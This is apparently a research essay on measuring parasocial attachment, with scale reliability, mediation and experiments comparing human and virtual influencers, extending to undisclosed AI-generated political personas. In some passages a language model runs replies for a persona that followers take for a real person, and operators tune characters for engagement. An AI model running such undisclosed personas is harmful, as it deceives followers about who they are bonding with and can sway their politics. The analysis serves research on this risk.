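Suppose a study using the Parasocial Interaction Scale reports that "parasocial interaction" made viewers more willing to follow an influencer's advice. The finding is about a bond if respondents rated someone they had followed for years, but mostly about first impressions if they rated a stranger after one clip, because people can't miss someone they have just met. In the second case, the finding may mean only that people take advice from those they like, which doesn't support claims about loyal followers.

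Friendship scales also mismeasure hostile followers. Respondents in the 2011 study felt parasocial interaction with figures they disliked, so someone who follows a persona to argue with it could score fairly high on the EPSI. The same person would score near the bottom on friendship items and look indifferent.

### Scoring one follower on two scales

Ruth, the bus driver who follows the farmer Cal, watches one of his videos, in which he mends a gate and never looks at the camera. She then fills in the short form of the Parasocial Interaction Scale and the EPSI scale.

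| Parasocial Interaction Scale: Ruth's view of Cal | Answer | EPSI: during the video, Ruth felt that Cal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching him is like being with a friend | 4 | was aware of her | 1 |
| He is natural and down to earth | 5 | knew she was there | 1 |
| She looks forward to his next video | 5 | knew she was aware of him | 2 |
| She would watch him on another programme | 4 | knew she was paying attention | 2 |
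| He seems to know what she wants to find out | 4 | knew she was reacting | 1 |
| She would read a news story about him | 4 | responded to what she said or did | 1 |
| She misses him after a long gap | 4 | | |
| She would like to meet him | 4 | | |
| She feels sorry for him when he slips up | 4 | | |
| She finds him attractive | 2 | | |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **Average** | **1.33** |

Respondents in the second survey by Möri and colleagues averaged 3.23 (SD 1.10) on the first scale, which puts Ruth 0.7 SD above the mean. They averaged 1.42 (SD 0.90) on EPSI, which puts her very slightly below it. A researcher using only the first scale would call her a devoted follower, but one using only EPSI would report that Cal has no special hold on her.

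Both scores are right, because Ruth has a bond with Cal but this video did not make her feel that he was talking to her. A stranger who saw a different clip, in which Cal leans towards the lens and asks how your week has been, might get the opposite pair of scores. The comparison with Möri and colleagues' average is rough, because a third of their instructions called for a disliked character, which lowers that average. Neither scale has an agreed cutoff for counting a person as attached.

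### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Nearly every study reports Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually accept 0.70 or more. Alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another on average, and also on how many items there are. If the items vary about equally, and *k* is their number and *r* the average correlation between pairs, then

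alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Stein et al. report an alpha of 0.78 for their 15 items and call it good. Solving the formula for the average correlation gives

*r* = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha) = 0.78 / (15 − 14 × 0.78) = 0.78 / 4.08 ≈ 0.19

So two items picked at random from that scale are only weakly related. PRISM's interaction part also has an alpha of 0.78, but it has only four items, with an average correlation of about 0.47. The two scales look equally good in a methods section, even though the PRISM items are much more closely related. Adding items raises alpha even if the new items are no more closely related than the old ones. With 30 items and an average correlation of 0.19, alpha would be about 0.88.

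A decent alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Stein et al.'s items came from three groups, of six, five and four. If items in the same group correlated at 0.5 and items from different groups at only 0.06, the average over all 105 pairs would still be about 0.19 and alpha would still be 0.78, even though the scale would be measuring three almost unrelated things. The real groups are probably more closely related than that, since Möri and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 to 0.64 between thoughts, feelings and outward reactions. But alpha can't show whether the items measure one thing, which is why they tested how the items group together.

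A very high alpha can also be a warning. Möri and colleagues found an alpha of 0.97 for the six EPSI items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between them. Respondents are more or less answering the same question six times, so the scale is reliable, but five of its items may be unnecessary.

Low reliability also makes real differences harder to detect. Random error in the answers spreads out the scores, so a given gap between two groups is smaller in SD units. At a reliability of 0.78, a true difference of 0.30 SD appears as about 0.26 SD (0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.78), which makes a small study slightly more likely to miss it.

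### Items that assume a real person

Some scale items make little sense for a figure who doesn't exist. The Parasocial Interaction Scale, for example, includes an item about wanting to meet the figure in person. A follower who knows that a persona is artificial may answer 1 because no meeting is possible, however fond of her he is. If that answer fell from 4 to 1 for every follower, the ten-item average would drop by 0.3 points, or about 0.27 SD on Möri and colleagues' figures. A study comparing followers who had been told the persona was artificial with followers who hadn't could then report that disclosure weakens the bond, even if the followers' feelings hadn't changed.

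Tukachinsky's friendship items avoid this problem but create another. In Möri and colleagues' version, most of them begin by asking respondents to suppose that the character was a real person. This works well for a television character. But followers who think an account belongs to an actual soldier would learn from this wording that he may not be real, and would start to wonder in the middle of the questionnaire. Researchers could cut the opening words, but their scale would then differ slightly from the one others have tested.

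Comparing attachment to human and artificial figures fairly requires measurement invariance, which means that two people with equally strong feelings should give the same answers whichever kind of figure they are rating. Researchers test for this by fitting one statistical model to both groups. They check whether each item is tied equally closely to the overall score in the two groups, and then whether people with equal overall scores answer each item alike. Möri and colleagues ran such a test between two of their own samples, and Boyd's team ran one across social media platforms, but neither compared a human figure with an artificial one. Stein et al. did compare a human with a virtual influencer, but they had only 179 participants. The guidelines that Möri and colleagues cite call for at least 300 to 500 even for an ordinary analysis of how items group together.

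Until somebody runs the test, researchers can at least remove the items that depend on the figure's existence and check whether their result still holds.

A different weakness of EPSI is that it treats the feeling of being noticed as an illusion, as it was with a newsreader in 1956. In *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, Hartmann describes an experiment on Twitch in which a performer thanked viewers by username, thanked them as a group, or did not address them. Viewers thanked by name felt most strongly that the exchange went both ways, and they were correct. Those thanked as a group also felt this more than those who were ignored, which Hartmann suggests might count as the illusion. A high EPSI score from a follower who has had replies therefore partly reflects real interaction. Followers may also feel noticed after watching the performer answer other people, so a busy comment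 section can raise the scores of people who never write.

If a language model answers comments for a synthetic persona, a follower can be right that something replied but wrong in thinking it was a person. Hartmann argues against extending the concept of parasocial interaction to cover this mistake, because whether people take a machine for a social being is a separate question with its own research. A questionnaire about a persona should therefore include a separate item asking whether the respondent believes she is a real person. This item should come last, so that it can't raise doubts before the respondent answers the attachment items.

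### Following a bond over time

Stein et al. took their measurements after a single three-minute video and recommend that later studies follow viewers across several encounters. Asking existing followers how long they have followed is quicker but doesn't work well. In Boyd and colleagues' data, the year in which people began to follow a celebrity had almost no relation to any part of PRISM, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.12. Boyd and colleagues see this as a good sign because it suggests that the scale isn't just measuring time, but their sample left out anyone who had lost interest and stopped following. How often respondents looked at the celebrity's posts correlated only slightly more strongly with PRISM, at 0.12 to 0.22, so a platform's viewing logs would be a poor substitute for asking people how they feel.

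A better design starts with people who don't yet know the persona and measures their attachment repeatedly. In *The impact of body-positive and fitspirational influencers on body satisfaction* (2026), participants saw one influencer's content on their phones every day for three weeks and answered surveys on days 1, 8, 15 and 22. Bonds grew clearly with only one of the three influencers, so daily contact alone is apparently not enough to build attachment. The sample shrank from 181 people in the first survey to 112 in the last.

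Losing 38% of the participants can inflate the average attachment score, because bored participants tend to leave first. If half of 100 people score 2 on an attachment scale and half score 4, the average is 3.0. If 30 of the low scorers quit, the average among the remaining 70 is 3.43, though nobody's feelings have changed. Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by comparing each person only with their own earlier score and by reporting the earlier scores of those who left. Even then, the people who stay may be unusually easy to win over.

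Long questionnaires make people quit sooner. Osterman and Hecmanczuk (2019), in *Parasocial Forgiveness*, found that a brief set of questions about closeness predicted whether people forgave a figure who had done something wrong about as well as the Parasocial Interaction Scale did. That makes a short measure a reasonable choice for weekly surveys, with a full scale at the beginning and the end. Their two studies did not address whether the short measure also picks up small changes from one week to the next.

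Breves and van Berlo (2025), in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships*, are working on a standard version of the repeated-exposure method, with shared videos and reference data that other teams can reuse. This would help research on synthetic personas a good deal, because two studies of "attachment" may currently differ in the persona, the number of exposures and the scale used to measure it, all at once.

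### Which scale to use

EPSI is the best choice for a single viewing because it is short, its scores change with what the figure does on screen, and its items don't depend on a history with the figure. Researchers should give it right after the clip, add two or three plain questions on liking, and report those answers as liking. Most people score near the bottom of the scale, so a study needs a large sample to find a difference between two personas. EPSI also suits video better than photographs, because a person in a still picture can't appear to react to the viewer.

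For people who have followed a persona for months, PRISM without its six identification items is the most sensible option. The remaining 16 items cover interest, knowledge and companionship, and Boyd and colleagues report acceptable reliability for each part separately. Tukachinsky's romantic items are worth adding if the account relies on the persona's looks. Since no cut-off exists, the same followers should also rate a human influencer they follow, for a rough comparison. The survey will overstate attachment if only keen followers agree to take part, so the researchers should report how many people they invited and how many answered.

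An analyst who has only the comments can't use any of these scales, because the commenters haven't answered the items. The analyst can instead sort the comments by behaviour. The obvious signs of attachment are requests for a reply and personal confidences, like those Foster and Emily Hart received. Defending the persona against mockery is another sign. Compliments and emojis should not count, and each person should be counted only once, however often they comment.

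Researchers should have two people code the same comments independently and measure their agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Signs of attachment are rare, so two coders can agree on most comments by luck. If each marked a random 2% of the comments, they would still agree on about 96% of them, nearly always that a comment shows no attachment, but kappa would be about zero.

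Even a careful count covers only the people who write. Hartmann notes that most followers of online performers never write, and a silent follower may be as attached as a talkative one. If the analyst finds 400 accounts under Foster's posts that confide in her or keep asking why she doesn't answer, they can report that number but can't use it to estimate what percentage of her followers are attached.

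## Comparing attachment to human and artificial influencers

People grow attached to film characters they know are fictional, so some probably grow attached to virtual influencers too. If that attachment is much weaker than attachment to a human influencer who posts the same material, research on human influencers overstates how much a synthetic persona can influence its followers. Several teams have compared the two, mostly using virtual influencers who entertain or sell things, and their results disagree. This is partly because the studies measured different things and partly because they differed in whether viewers knew the influencer was artificial.

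### Two streamers in witch costumes

Stein et al. ran an early experiment with recordings from the video game streaming platform Twitch. They searched hundreds of channels for a human and a virtual streamer who were otherwise as similar as possible, and chose MeghanYeah and CodeMiko, who had both played the same part of the horror game *Resident Evil 8* in similar witch costumes. MeghanYeah appears on screen as herself. CodeMiko is a realistic digital character, and software makes her copy the movements of a real streamer, Youna Kang. The researchers cut each recording from about 20 minutes to three, with matching scenes and the same number of emotional outbursts.

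They randomly assigned 179 people, most of them students, to watch one of the two clips. They had preregistered the prediction that the human streamer would evoke more parasocial interaction.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | CodeMiko (virtual) | MeghanYeah (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial interaction | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| Looks human | 2.75 | 3.97 |
| Seems to have a human mind | 3.35 | 4.07 |
| Is similar to the viewer | 1.85 | 2.21 |
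| Is someone the viewer would like to resemble | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Enjoyment of the clip | 2.69 | 3.10 |

The prediction failed. Viewers could tell that CodeMiko was less human than the other influencer, and they enjoyed her clip less, but they reported slightly more parasocial interaction with her. That 0.09-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.25 points in CodeMiko's favour, or from about −0.13 to 0.46 SD. A human lead of more than 0.13 SD therefore fits the data poorly, and a smaller one would hardly matter. The virtual streamer could still lead by nearly half an SD, so the experiment doesn't show that the two were equal.

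The interval allows for chance in who took part, but not for the choice of streamers. Because there was only one streamer of each kind, anything peculiar to MeghanYeah or CodeMiko looks like a difference between human and virtual influencers, and another pair might have given a different result.

### Mediation and suppression

Stein et al. also used mediation analysis to examine why the scores were so close. This method splits one variable's effect on another into parts that run through variables measured in between. They expected that a human streamer would seem to have more of a mind and be more like the viewer, and that both impressions would raise parasocial interaction.

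Each such route has two steps. MeghanYeah scored 0.72 points higher than CodeMiko on having a human mind. Among viewers whose other ratings were similar, each extra point on that scale was associated with about 0.14 more points of parasocial interaction. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.10 through the impression of a mind. For similarity, the gap of 0.36 points times about 0.25 gives 0.09. The direct effect is whatever the measured routes leave unexplained. In the following table, positive numbers favour the human streamer.

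| Part of the effect | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through seeming to have a human mind | +0.10 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Through similarity to the viewer | +0.09 | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| Through looking human | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| Through being someone to resemble | +0.01 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| All indirect effects together | +0.17 | |
| Direct effect | −0.26 | −0.44 to −0.08 |
| Total | −0.09 | −0.25 to 0.07 |

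The direct effect of −0.26 and the indirect effects of 0.17 add up to the total effect of −0.09. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, because the opposing effects hide one another. Taken at face value, the results mean that CodeMiko lost some attachment because she seemed less human and less like the viewers, but gained slightly more from something the researchers hadn't measured.

That reading needs some caution because Stein et al. randomized which streamer each viewer watched, but not how similar the viewer felt to her. Viewers gave all their ratings in one questionnaire after the clip, so people may have rated a streamer as more similar to themselves because they had come to like her. This would exaggerate the indirect effects.

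It would exaggerate the direct effect too. The −0.26 compares viewers who rated the two streamers as equally human, equally similar and so on. A viewer who found CodeMiko as human as most people found MeghanYeah probably liked her unusually much or gave high ratings in general, and would have reported more parasocial interaction anyway. Some of CodeMiko's advantage in the direct effect may therefore come from the method. The total effect of −0.09 relies only on random assignment, which makes it the most trustworthy number in the table.

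Stein et al. think novelty is the most likely cause of the advantage, if it is real, since many viewers had probably never seen a character like CodeMiko. They also mention another possible cause, a small box of viewers' messages that appeared only in her clip. For political personas, it matters more that a human performer played CodeMiko, so viewers were in effect comparing two women, one of whom appeared as a digital character. A persona whose words and gestures are AI-generated might do worse.

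### Four weeks with one influencer

Parasocial interaction after three minutes is weak evidence of a bond. A Dutch experiment followed 185 young women for a month. The University of Amsterdam staff page *Dr. P.L. (Priska) Breves* lists the original paper, *Making and breaking parasocial relationships with human and virtual influencers* (Breves and Z. M. C. van Berlo, *Media Psychology*, 2025). MediaCat's trade-press article *Study* describes the method and main results.

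Each participant saw a post or story by one female influencer every day and answered questions about her five times. The human version of the influencer appeared in ordinary photographs. To create the virtual version, the researchers ran the photographs through the Snapchat filter "Beauty Cartoon" and added hashtags such as #virtualinfluencer. The two profiles were otherwise the same, so they matched more closely than two separate streamers could.

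Women moved through the four stages of Tukachinsky and Stever's model in much the same way with the human and the artificial influencer, although Breves and van Berlo had expected more of them to reach the later stages with the human. On the last day, the researchers showed participants one more post, told them it was the final one, and asked how they felt. The researchers had expected the human's departure to hurt more, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

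This is the most relevant experiment for judging a persona, because it measures a bond as it forms and includes a kind of loss. However, it may have been too small to detect a modest human advantage. With about 92 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero would extend roughly 0.29 SD in each direction for a single measurement. Comparing several measurements narrows the interval somewhat, but dropout widens it.

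MediaCat also doesn't report how many women reached the last stages. Similar progress might mean that both groups became attached or that neither got far, as happened with two of the three influencers in the three-week body-image study.

The filter made a real woman's photographs slightly cartoonish, and some participants may have seen a real woman who liked filters, despite the hashtags labeling her as artificial. If so, the comparison was weaker than it looks. But the hashtags disclosed the artificiality from the first day, which operators of political personas usually avoid doing. If bonds formed equally well despite that disclosure, a character who passes as human should form them at least as easily.

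### Studies in which humans do better

Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial presence, real-life influence?*, found a clear advantage for the human influencer. In October 2021 they showed 443 people in the United Kingdom, aged 16 to 26, three Instagram posts in which "Ava" describes her insomnia and what she does about it. Each participant saw one of three versions at random: a real woman in unedited photographs, an Ava edited to look computer-generated but still human, or a cartoon. None of the versions mentioned whether she was real.

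On a seven-point scale (SD 1.49), participants reported 0.31 points less parasocial interaction with the human-looking artificial Ava than with the real woman (interval 0.03 to 0.58), or about 0.21 SD. The cartoon scored 0.59 points lower than the real woman (0.32 to 0.86), or about 0.40 SD. The result for the human-looking version conflicts less with Stein et al.'s than it seems to, because both studies' intervals include a human lead of 0.02 to 0.13 SD.

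Ava's subject, poor sleep, mattered more than whether she looked computer-generated. Among people who saw the real woman, each extra point on a seven-point measure of their own sleep trouble went with 0.64 more points of parasocial interaction, twice the drop from looking computer-generated. People who sleep badly may respond more warmly to anyone who talks about it. Still, this suggests that a persona could make up for a slightly artificial face by posting about something her followers worry about.

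Saumer and colleagues conclude that computer-made influencers have limited persuasive power, at least for health, but their figures on persuasion hardly support this. Each point of parasocial interaction was associated with a 0.28-point stronger intention to live in a way that protects sleep, so the human-looking Ava's 0.31-point deficit in parasocial interaction would lower intentions by about 0.09 points. Her direct effect on intentions was 0.19 points in her favour, which may be chance. The net difference is 0.10 points in her favour, which puts her effectively level with the real woman. The experiment also had no group that saw no posts, so it can't show that any version of Ava changed anyone's intentions.

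In *Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers*, Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo (2026) report a bigger lead for human influencers from a much larger experiment. They interviewed 1,681 social media users, approached in public places in Spanish cities, and randomly assigned each person to a human or a virtual influencer, who promoted either a cosmetic cream or a nutritional supplement. In their statistical model, people identified more with the human influencers and felt a stronger bond with them, particularly when the product was the cream.

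One table in the paper seems to contradict this, with a correlation of only 0.024 between the type of influencer and the bond. When two groups are equally large, the gap between them in SD is roughly twice the correlation, so this would be a gap of only about 0.05 SD. The same table gives much higher correlations for the type of *product*, 0.375 with the bond and 0.323 with identification. Twice 0.323 is about 0.65, almost exactly the model's coefficient for the effect of the *influencer* on identification (0.652).

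Somebody probably swapped two labels, in either the table or the model. If the mistake is in the table, people felt closer to the human influencers than to the virtual ones, by about 0.75 SD. If it is in the model, the difference came from the product, and people felt equally close to human and virtual influencers. The mistake is more likely to be in the table, because it seems unlikely that a face cream makes people feel so much closer to whoever promotes it.

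A lead of 0.75 SD would still be weak evidence about virtual influencers in general. The human influencers were the Spanish stars Rosalía (27.6 million followers) and Aitana (4 million), and the virtual ones were Lil Miquela (2.5 million) and Bermuda (224,000). Many participants had presumably known Rosalía's music for years, so the experiment compares an established bond with a star to a first impression of a computer-made character.

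Some studies measure only buying intentions. *The effectiveness of virtual vs. human influencers in digital marketing* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2024) compared AYAYI, a virtual influencer popular in China, with a human influencer chosen for resemblance to AYAYI using facial recognition software. The 427 participants saw the same perfume advertisement with each face, one after the other, for 11 seconds each. They rated their intention to buy at 5.35 out of 7 with the human and 4.72 with AYAYI, a gap of about 0.48 SD, and felt closer to the human. But 11 seconds is too short to form a bond, and people who see both versions can guess what the researchers are comparing. The analysis also treats each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes its margins of error unreliable.

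The evidence closest to politics concerns climate change. The University of Florida's *Look Who's Talking* summarises four studies by Fanjue Liu and Leping You, in which participants read news articles containing an influencer's Instagram posts about climate action. The researchers told some participants that the influencer was human and others that it was powered by AI, and gave a control group no information. Participants thought the influencers described as human were both more self-interested and more authentic. Liu and You did not measure attachment, and people can find someone authentic without feeling close to them. But a major strength of their design is that all the influencers were virtual or fictional, so the differences came from what participants believed about them.

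### Looks, minds, similarity, eeriness and novelty

Researchers offer several explanations for why people might respond less to a virtual influencer, and the experiments support them to different degrees.

The simplest explanation is how human the influencer looks. *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (Boccacino, 2025) reports research by T. Makana Chock at Syracuse University, which found that people trust and follow virtual influencers more readily when they are hard to tell from real people. Saumer and colleagues likewise found that parasocial interaction fell as Ava became less realistic. Stein et al., however, found that looking human made no difference once they accounted for the other ratings. They suspect that this is peculiar to Twitch, where viewers care more about what a streamer says and does. Political accounts that consist mainly of photographs resemble Ava's posts more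 than a game stream.

Whether people sense a mind in an influencer may matter more than whether its face is human. Willemsen, Withuis and colleagues (2024), in *How does persuasion knowledge differ between humanlike virtual influencers and human influencers?*, found that people attribute fewer intentions and less emotion to humanlike virtual influencers than to human ones. Participants who sensed fewer intentions were less aware that someone was trying to sell them something, while those who sensed less emotion were more sceptical. Apart from these effects, people were less sceptical of the virtual influencer. MediaCat's *Human vs virtual influencers* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with only 105 students, who saw both kinds of content. Like Stein et al.'s analysis, this one shows suppression, and the same doubt applies because the researchers couldn't assign how much emotion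 a participant saw in the influencer.

Similarity is the other route to attachment that Stein et al. found. Their viewers felt they had little in common with either streamer, and least with CodeMiko. Liu, Zhang and Lin's measure of closeness also included similarity. A virtual influencer can't have had a childhood like the viewer's, but the operator of a political persona can invent one, along with a home town, a job and a set of opinions. This could remove the virtual persona's disadvantage among followers who share those opinions. Opponents would feel as little in common with the character as with a real person who held the same views.

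The uncanny valley is the idea that a figure who looks almost human is creepier than one who is obviously not. It is a popular explanation for people's unease with virtual influencers, but it fits the results of Saumer and colleagues badly, although they cite it to explain them. The edited Ava did better than the cartoon, and she should have done worse if near-human faces were the most unsettling.

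Saumer and colleagues' results faintly hint that looking almost human may have reduced parasocial interaction with Ava more than seeming artificial would explain. Participants rated how computer-generated she seemed. The printed figures suggest that the human-looking version scored 0.64 points above the real woman and the cartoon 2.25 points above her, although the paper labels these numbers as test statistics. If they are differences in points, the human-looking Ava's increase in perceived artificiality over the real woman was only 28% of the cartoon's, but her loss in parasocial interaction was 53% of the cartoon's. The interval around that loss is so wide that this could easily be chance.

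University of Florida's *Study* describes a survey of 826 Instagram users in which Fanjue Liu and Rang Wang linked an influencer's humanness, attractiveness and eeriness to the strength of the bond, through trust and the wish to be like the influencer. People who already feel attached to a character may well stop finding her eerie, so a survey like this can't show which came first. The finding that existing and prospective followers judged virtual influencers by different criteria is more useful, because nearly all the experiments recruit strangers, who may give an odd-looking hand far more weight than long-time followers do.

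Finally, novelty would help virtual influencers, and its effect should wear off. The Dutch experiment tests this indirectly. Novelty should have given the virtual influencer an early lead that shrank over the month, but MediaCat reports similar progress in both groups. Liu and You also found that novelty did not moderate their results, though they were studying authenticity.

*Sweet escape*, an experiment on empathy and social media engagement, found a different advantage for virtual influencers. Highly empathetic people preferred the virtual influencer, perhaps because they found her feelings less demanding than a real person's. The preference disappeared when participants did not know she was virtual.

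The following table sets the studies side by side, because several that seem to disagree were measuring different things.

| Study | Design | What participants could tell about the virtual figure | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein et al. | Random groups | Visibly animated | Parasocial interaction after 3 minutes | No clear difference |
| Dutch experiment, in MediaCat | Two groups for four weeks | Labelled virtual by hashtags | Stages of a bond and its end | No clear difference |
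| Saumer and colleagues | Random groups | No information beyond the pictures | Parasocial interaction after 3 posts, health intentions | Human ahead on interaction, level on intentions |
| Rejón-Guardia and colleagues | Random groups | Well-known virtual characters | Bond, identification, buying intention | Human ahead, if the labels are right |
| Liu and colleagues | Everyone saw both | Most recognised her as virtual | Closeness, credibility, buying intention | Human ahead |
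| Climate posts, in University of Florida | Separate groups | Told "human", "AI" or nothing | Authenticity and motives | "Human" more authentic |
| Instagram users, in University of Florida | Survey | Knew she was virtual | Bond | No human comparison |
| Willemsen and colleagues | Experiment | Humanlike | Scepticism of advertising | Mixed |

Only the first four rows compare human and virtual figures on parasocial interaction or a bond. Two show no clear difference. The other two show higher scores for the human figures, but in one the gap was small for the version of Ava that looked human, and in the other the fame of the human influencers inflated it.

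### When followers believe that the persona is human

In most of these experiments, participants knew or could see that the virtual figure was artificial. Followers of an undisclosed political persona may not know that it is artificial. Suppose that Cal, the dairy farmer, is an invention with a photorealistic face, and that Ruth has no idea. She has no reason to think that he lacks a mind or feelings, and he seems like her sort of person because his operator wrote him that way. She therefore doesn't form the impressions of less mind and less similarity that put CodeMiko at a disadvantage.

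Ruth should therefore feel roughly what she would feel for a real farmer who posted the same videos. Two findings support this. In the climate studies, participants rated an invented influencer as more authentic when they thought it was human. In *Sweet escape*, the difference between the human and the virtual influencer disappeared when participants didn't know which was which. Neither finding concerns politics or a bond that lasts for months, but both suggest that people respond mostly to what they believe an influencer is.

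The advantages of being virtual disappear for the same reason. Ruth can't be charmed by Cal's novelty as a digital farmer or enjoy him as an escape from real people's problems. So there is no reason to expect stronger attachment to an undisclosed persona than to a comparable human, unless its operator can invent a more likeable life than most people have. An operator can test several characters and keep the one that gets the most comments, which a real farmer cannot do.

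Some followers will notice that the persona is artificial, and the share who do should determine how much weaker the average bond is than with a human equivalent. As a rough guide, suppose that followers who notice lose 0.40 SD of warmth, as viewers of the cartoon Ava did, and that the rest lose none. If one follower in ten notices, the average bond is 0.04 SD weaker, a difference too small for any realistic survey to detect. If half notice, it is 0.20 SD weaker, about the same loss as for the human-looking Ava.

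This calculation may overstate the loss, because noticing that a persona is artificial doesn't always end the attachment. *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans*, a review of research on artificial characters, concludes that parasocial connection can develop even when people know this. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study in which participants knew that an influencer was AI-generated, yet their responses still varied with whether they liked her, trusted her or felt understood by her. The study reports associations from a single exposure and doesn't compare her with a human, so it shows that such feelings occur but not how strong they are.

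*The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement* quotes a user who told an AI influencer, "You always understand me better than my real friends." Such comments come only from followers who write, but they suggest why a persona that answers its followers may create closer bonds than one that only posts, even among people who have guessed that it is artificial.

Knowing from the start that an influencer is artificial also differs from finding out later. All participants in the virtual group of the Dutch experiment had seen the hashtags since the first day, and the end of the relationship meant only that the posts stopped. A follower who learns after a year that a persona is artificial loses the person she thought she knew. Experiments on labels address part of this difference, but the equal attachment in the Dutch study is not evidence that a bond would survive such a discovery.

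In an experiment with 220 German social media users, Breves and colleagues found that physical attraction to an influencer forms fairly quickly while emotional affection takes longer. A three-minute experiment can therefore measure the kind of attraction that drew many men to Jessica Foster's photographs, but probably misses the affection that led a few subscribers to tell Emily Hart about their marriages. If a generated character can prompt desire as easily as a photograph of a real woman but sustains affection less well, brief studies would overstate its followers' attachment.

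Attachment to an artificial influencer may well weaken over time. A long-running persona has to stay consistent with what it said months earlier, and its posts have to show it aging, falling ill and sometimes spending time with friends. Generated characters are still prone to inconsistencies, like the character whose appearance changed six times in 37 videos. Someone who follows a persona for a year has many more chances to notice them than a study participant who sees three posts. Followers who notice may leave, and a survey of those who remain would then overestimate how attached people become to the persona. Dropouts can cause the same bias in any study that runs for weeks.

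Political content could either weaken or strengthen attachment to an artificial influencer. Viewers of a game stream or a perfume advertisement have little reason to ask who the speaker really is, but a stranger with strong views on immigration invites the question, at least from people who disagree. Supporters may be less inclined to ask, because they gain something from a soldier or a farmer who confirms what they already think. Shared opinions also provide the similarity to the audience that virtual influencers otherwise lack. An undisclosed persona should therefore come closest to matching a human influencer among followers who already agreed with it, who are probably the majority.

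Analysts can reasonably start by assuming that followers who believe a persona is real are about as attached to it as they would be to a similar human influencer, or up to roughly 0.2 SD less attached if its artificiality shows. None of the experiments tested this with a photorealistic political character that participants took for a real person. A direct test would show two groups the same posts for several months, one with a real person's face and the other with a generated face, without telling either group which it had, and debrief everyone afterwards. It would need several faces of each kind so that one unusually appealing face couldn't determine the result.

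Some of this research is under way. The University of Amsterdam lists a six-week study in which Breves and her colleagues use an AI-generated influencer to examine how followers respond to consistent and inconsistent messages about sustainability. Breves, van Berlo and J. Strycharz received a grant in 2025 to study how AI and human influencers affect bias, social equality and political engagement. A four-year project starting in January 2027 will examine how young adults compare themselves with AI-generated influencers and whether knowing that the influencers are artificial changes this.

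## How much human influencers change political views

Followers who believe a synthetic persona is a real person should respond to it roughly as they would to a human influencer, so the effect of human influencers is the natural baseline. In the best experiment so far, people paid to follow political influencers for several months ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than people who were left alone. The evidence that attachment to the influencers caused the shift is much weaker.

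### Why attached followers tend to agree

*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) combined the results of 120 studies from four decades. It found a strong correlation between how close people feel to a media figure and how much that figure persuades them.

Much of the evidence comes from surveys, so the correlation could partly reflect prior agreement. It could also reflect perceived similarity, which the meta-analysis found to be strongly correlated with bonds. Suppose followers' dislike of the fuel tax before they found Cal correlates at 0.6 with their bond and at 0.7 with their current opinion of the tax. The bond and the current opinion would then correlate at 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) even if Cal had changed no one's mind.

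Loneliness is a less likely explanation. It could create a correlation if lonely people both formed stronger bonds and were easier to persuade, but Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and bonds. They also found that lasting bonds and momentary parasocial interaction did not differ in their effects on persuasion, which is odd if persuasion depends on trust that builds up over months. Part of the reason may be that researchers often measured both with the same questionnaire items about friendship.

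Advertising researchers have often compared an influencer's followers with non-followers, treating following as a stand-in for the bond. According to Breves and colleagues, followers in these studies were consistently easier to persuade. But people choose whom to follow, so the comparison has the same weakness as a survey. Breves and colleagues instead varied whether participants saw an influencer they could find romantically attractive, and this had no significant overall effect on their intention to buy. This is weak evidence that Jessica Foster's looks alone would have done little to persuade her admirers, because an experiment with 220 people could easily miss a modest effect.

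The closest political equivalent of these surveys is *Political Content From Virtual 'Friends'* (Harff, 2022), a study from KU Leuven in Belgium. Two German influencers, who normally posted about cooking, family and university life but had once joined a post about the humanitarian crisis in Yemen, helped to recruit 1,312 of their female followers. Women who felt more similar to the influencer and trusted her more reported a stronger bond, and those with a stronger bond said that she had aroused their interest in politics more. Women who felt similar to her also reported more interest regardless of the bond. The study surveyed only women who followed the two influencers, and only once, so those who already cared about politics might have felt closer to an influencer who mentioned it. Greater interest in politics also doesn't mean that the women changed their views.

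### An experiment with 4,716 Americans

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, avoided much of this problem by choosing at random whom people would be encouraged to follow. In August 2024 they recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Participants answered surveys at the start, in the run-up to the presidential election and in January 2025. Of the participants, 46% leaned Democratic and 26% leaned Republican.

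Most participants received recommendations for five influencers they didn't already follow, which an algorithm chose to suit their interests. Each person's five came from one of three pools of 20:

- *Mostly apolitical* influencers made videos about subjects like food, fashion or celebrities. The Better Internet Initiative, a progressive programme, also paid them to make about ten non-partisan videos a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health.
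- *Political* influencers covered the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view.
- *Non-political* influencers made comedy sketches, travel videos and the like. This group served as a placebo, because its members were also encouraged to follow new accounts but saw almost no progressive content.

When Chmel and colleagues had a language model classify the influencers' videos, it labelled 20%, 77% and 10% of them as political, respectively.

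They also varied how hard they pushed people to watch. Some participants got only the recommendations. Others could earn a dollar for each influencer they followed. A third group took nine quizzes, one every two weeks, and earned $20 for each one on which they got at least four of five questions right. The questions covered non-political details of the videos so that the quizzes wouldn't teach anyone politics.

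Two further groups followed nobody for the study. One received five bullet points by text and email every two weeks, summarising the issues the initiative's influencers could make videos about. The other, the pure control group, received nothing. Out of every 13 participants, one was assigned to each of the nine combinations of influencer type and incentive, two to the bullet points and two to the pure control group. Each combination started with about 360 people.

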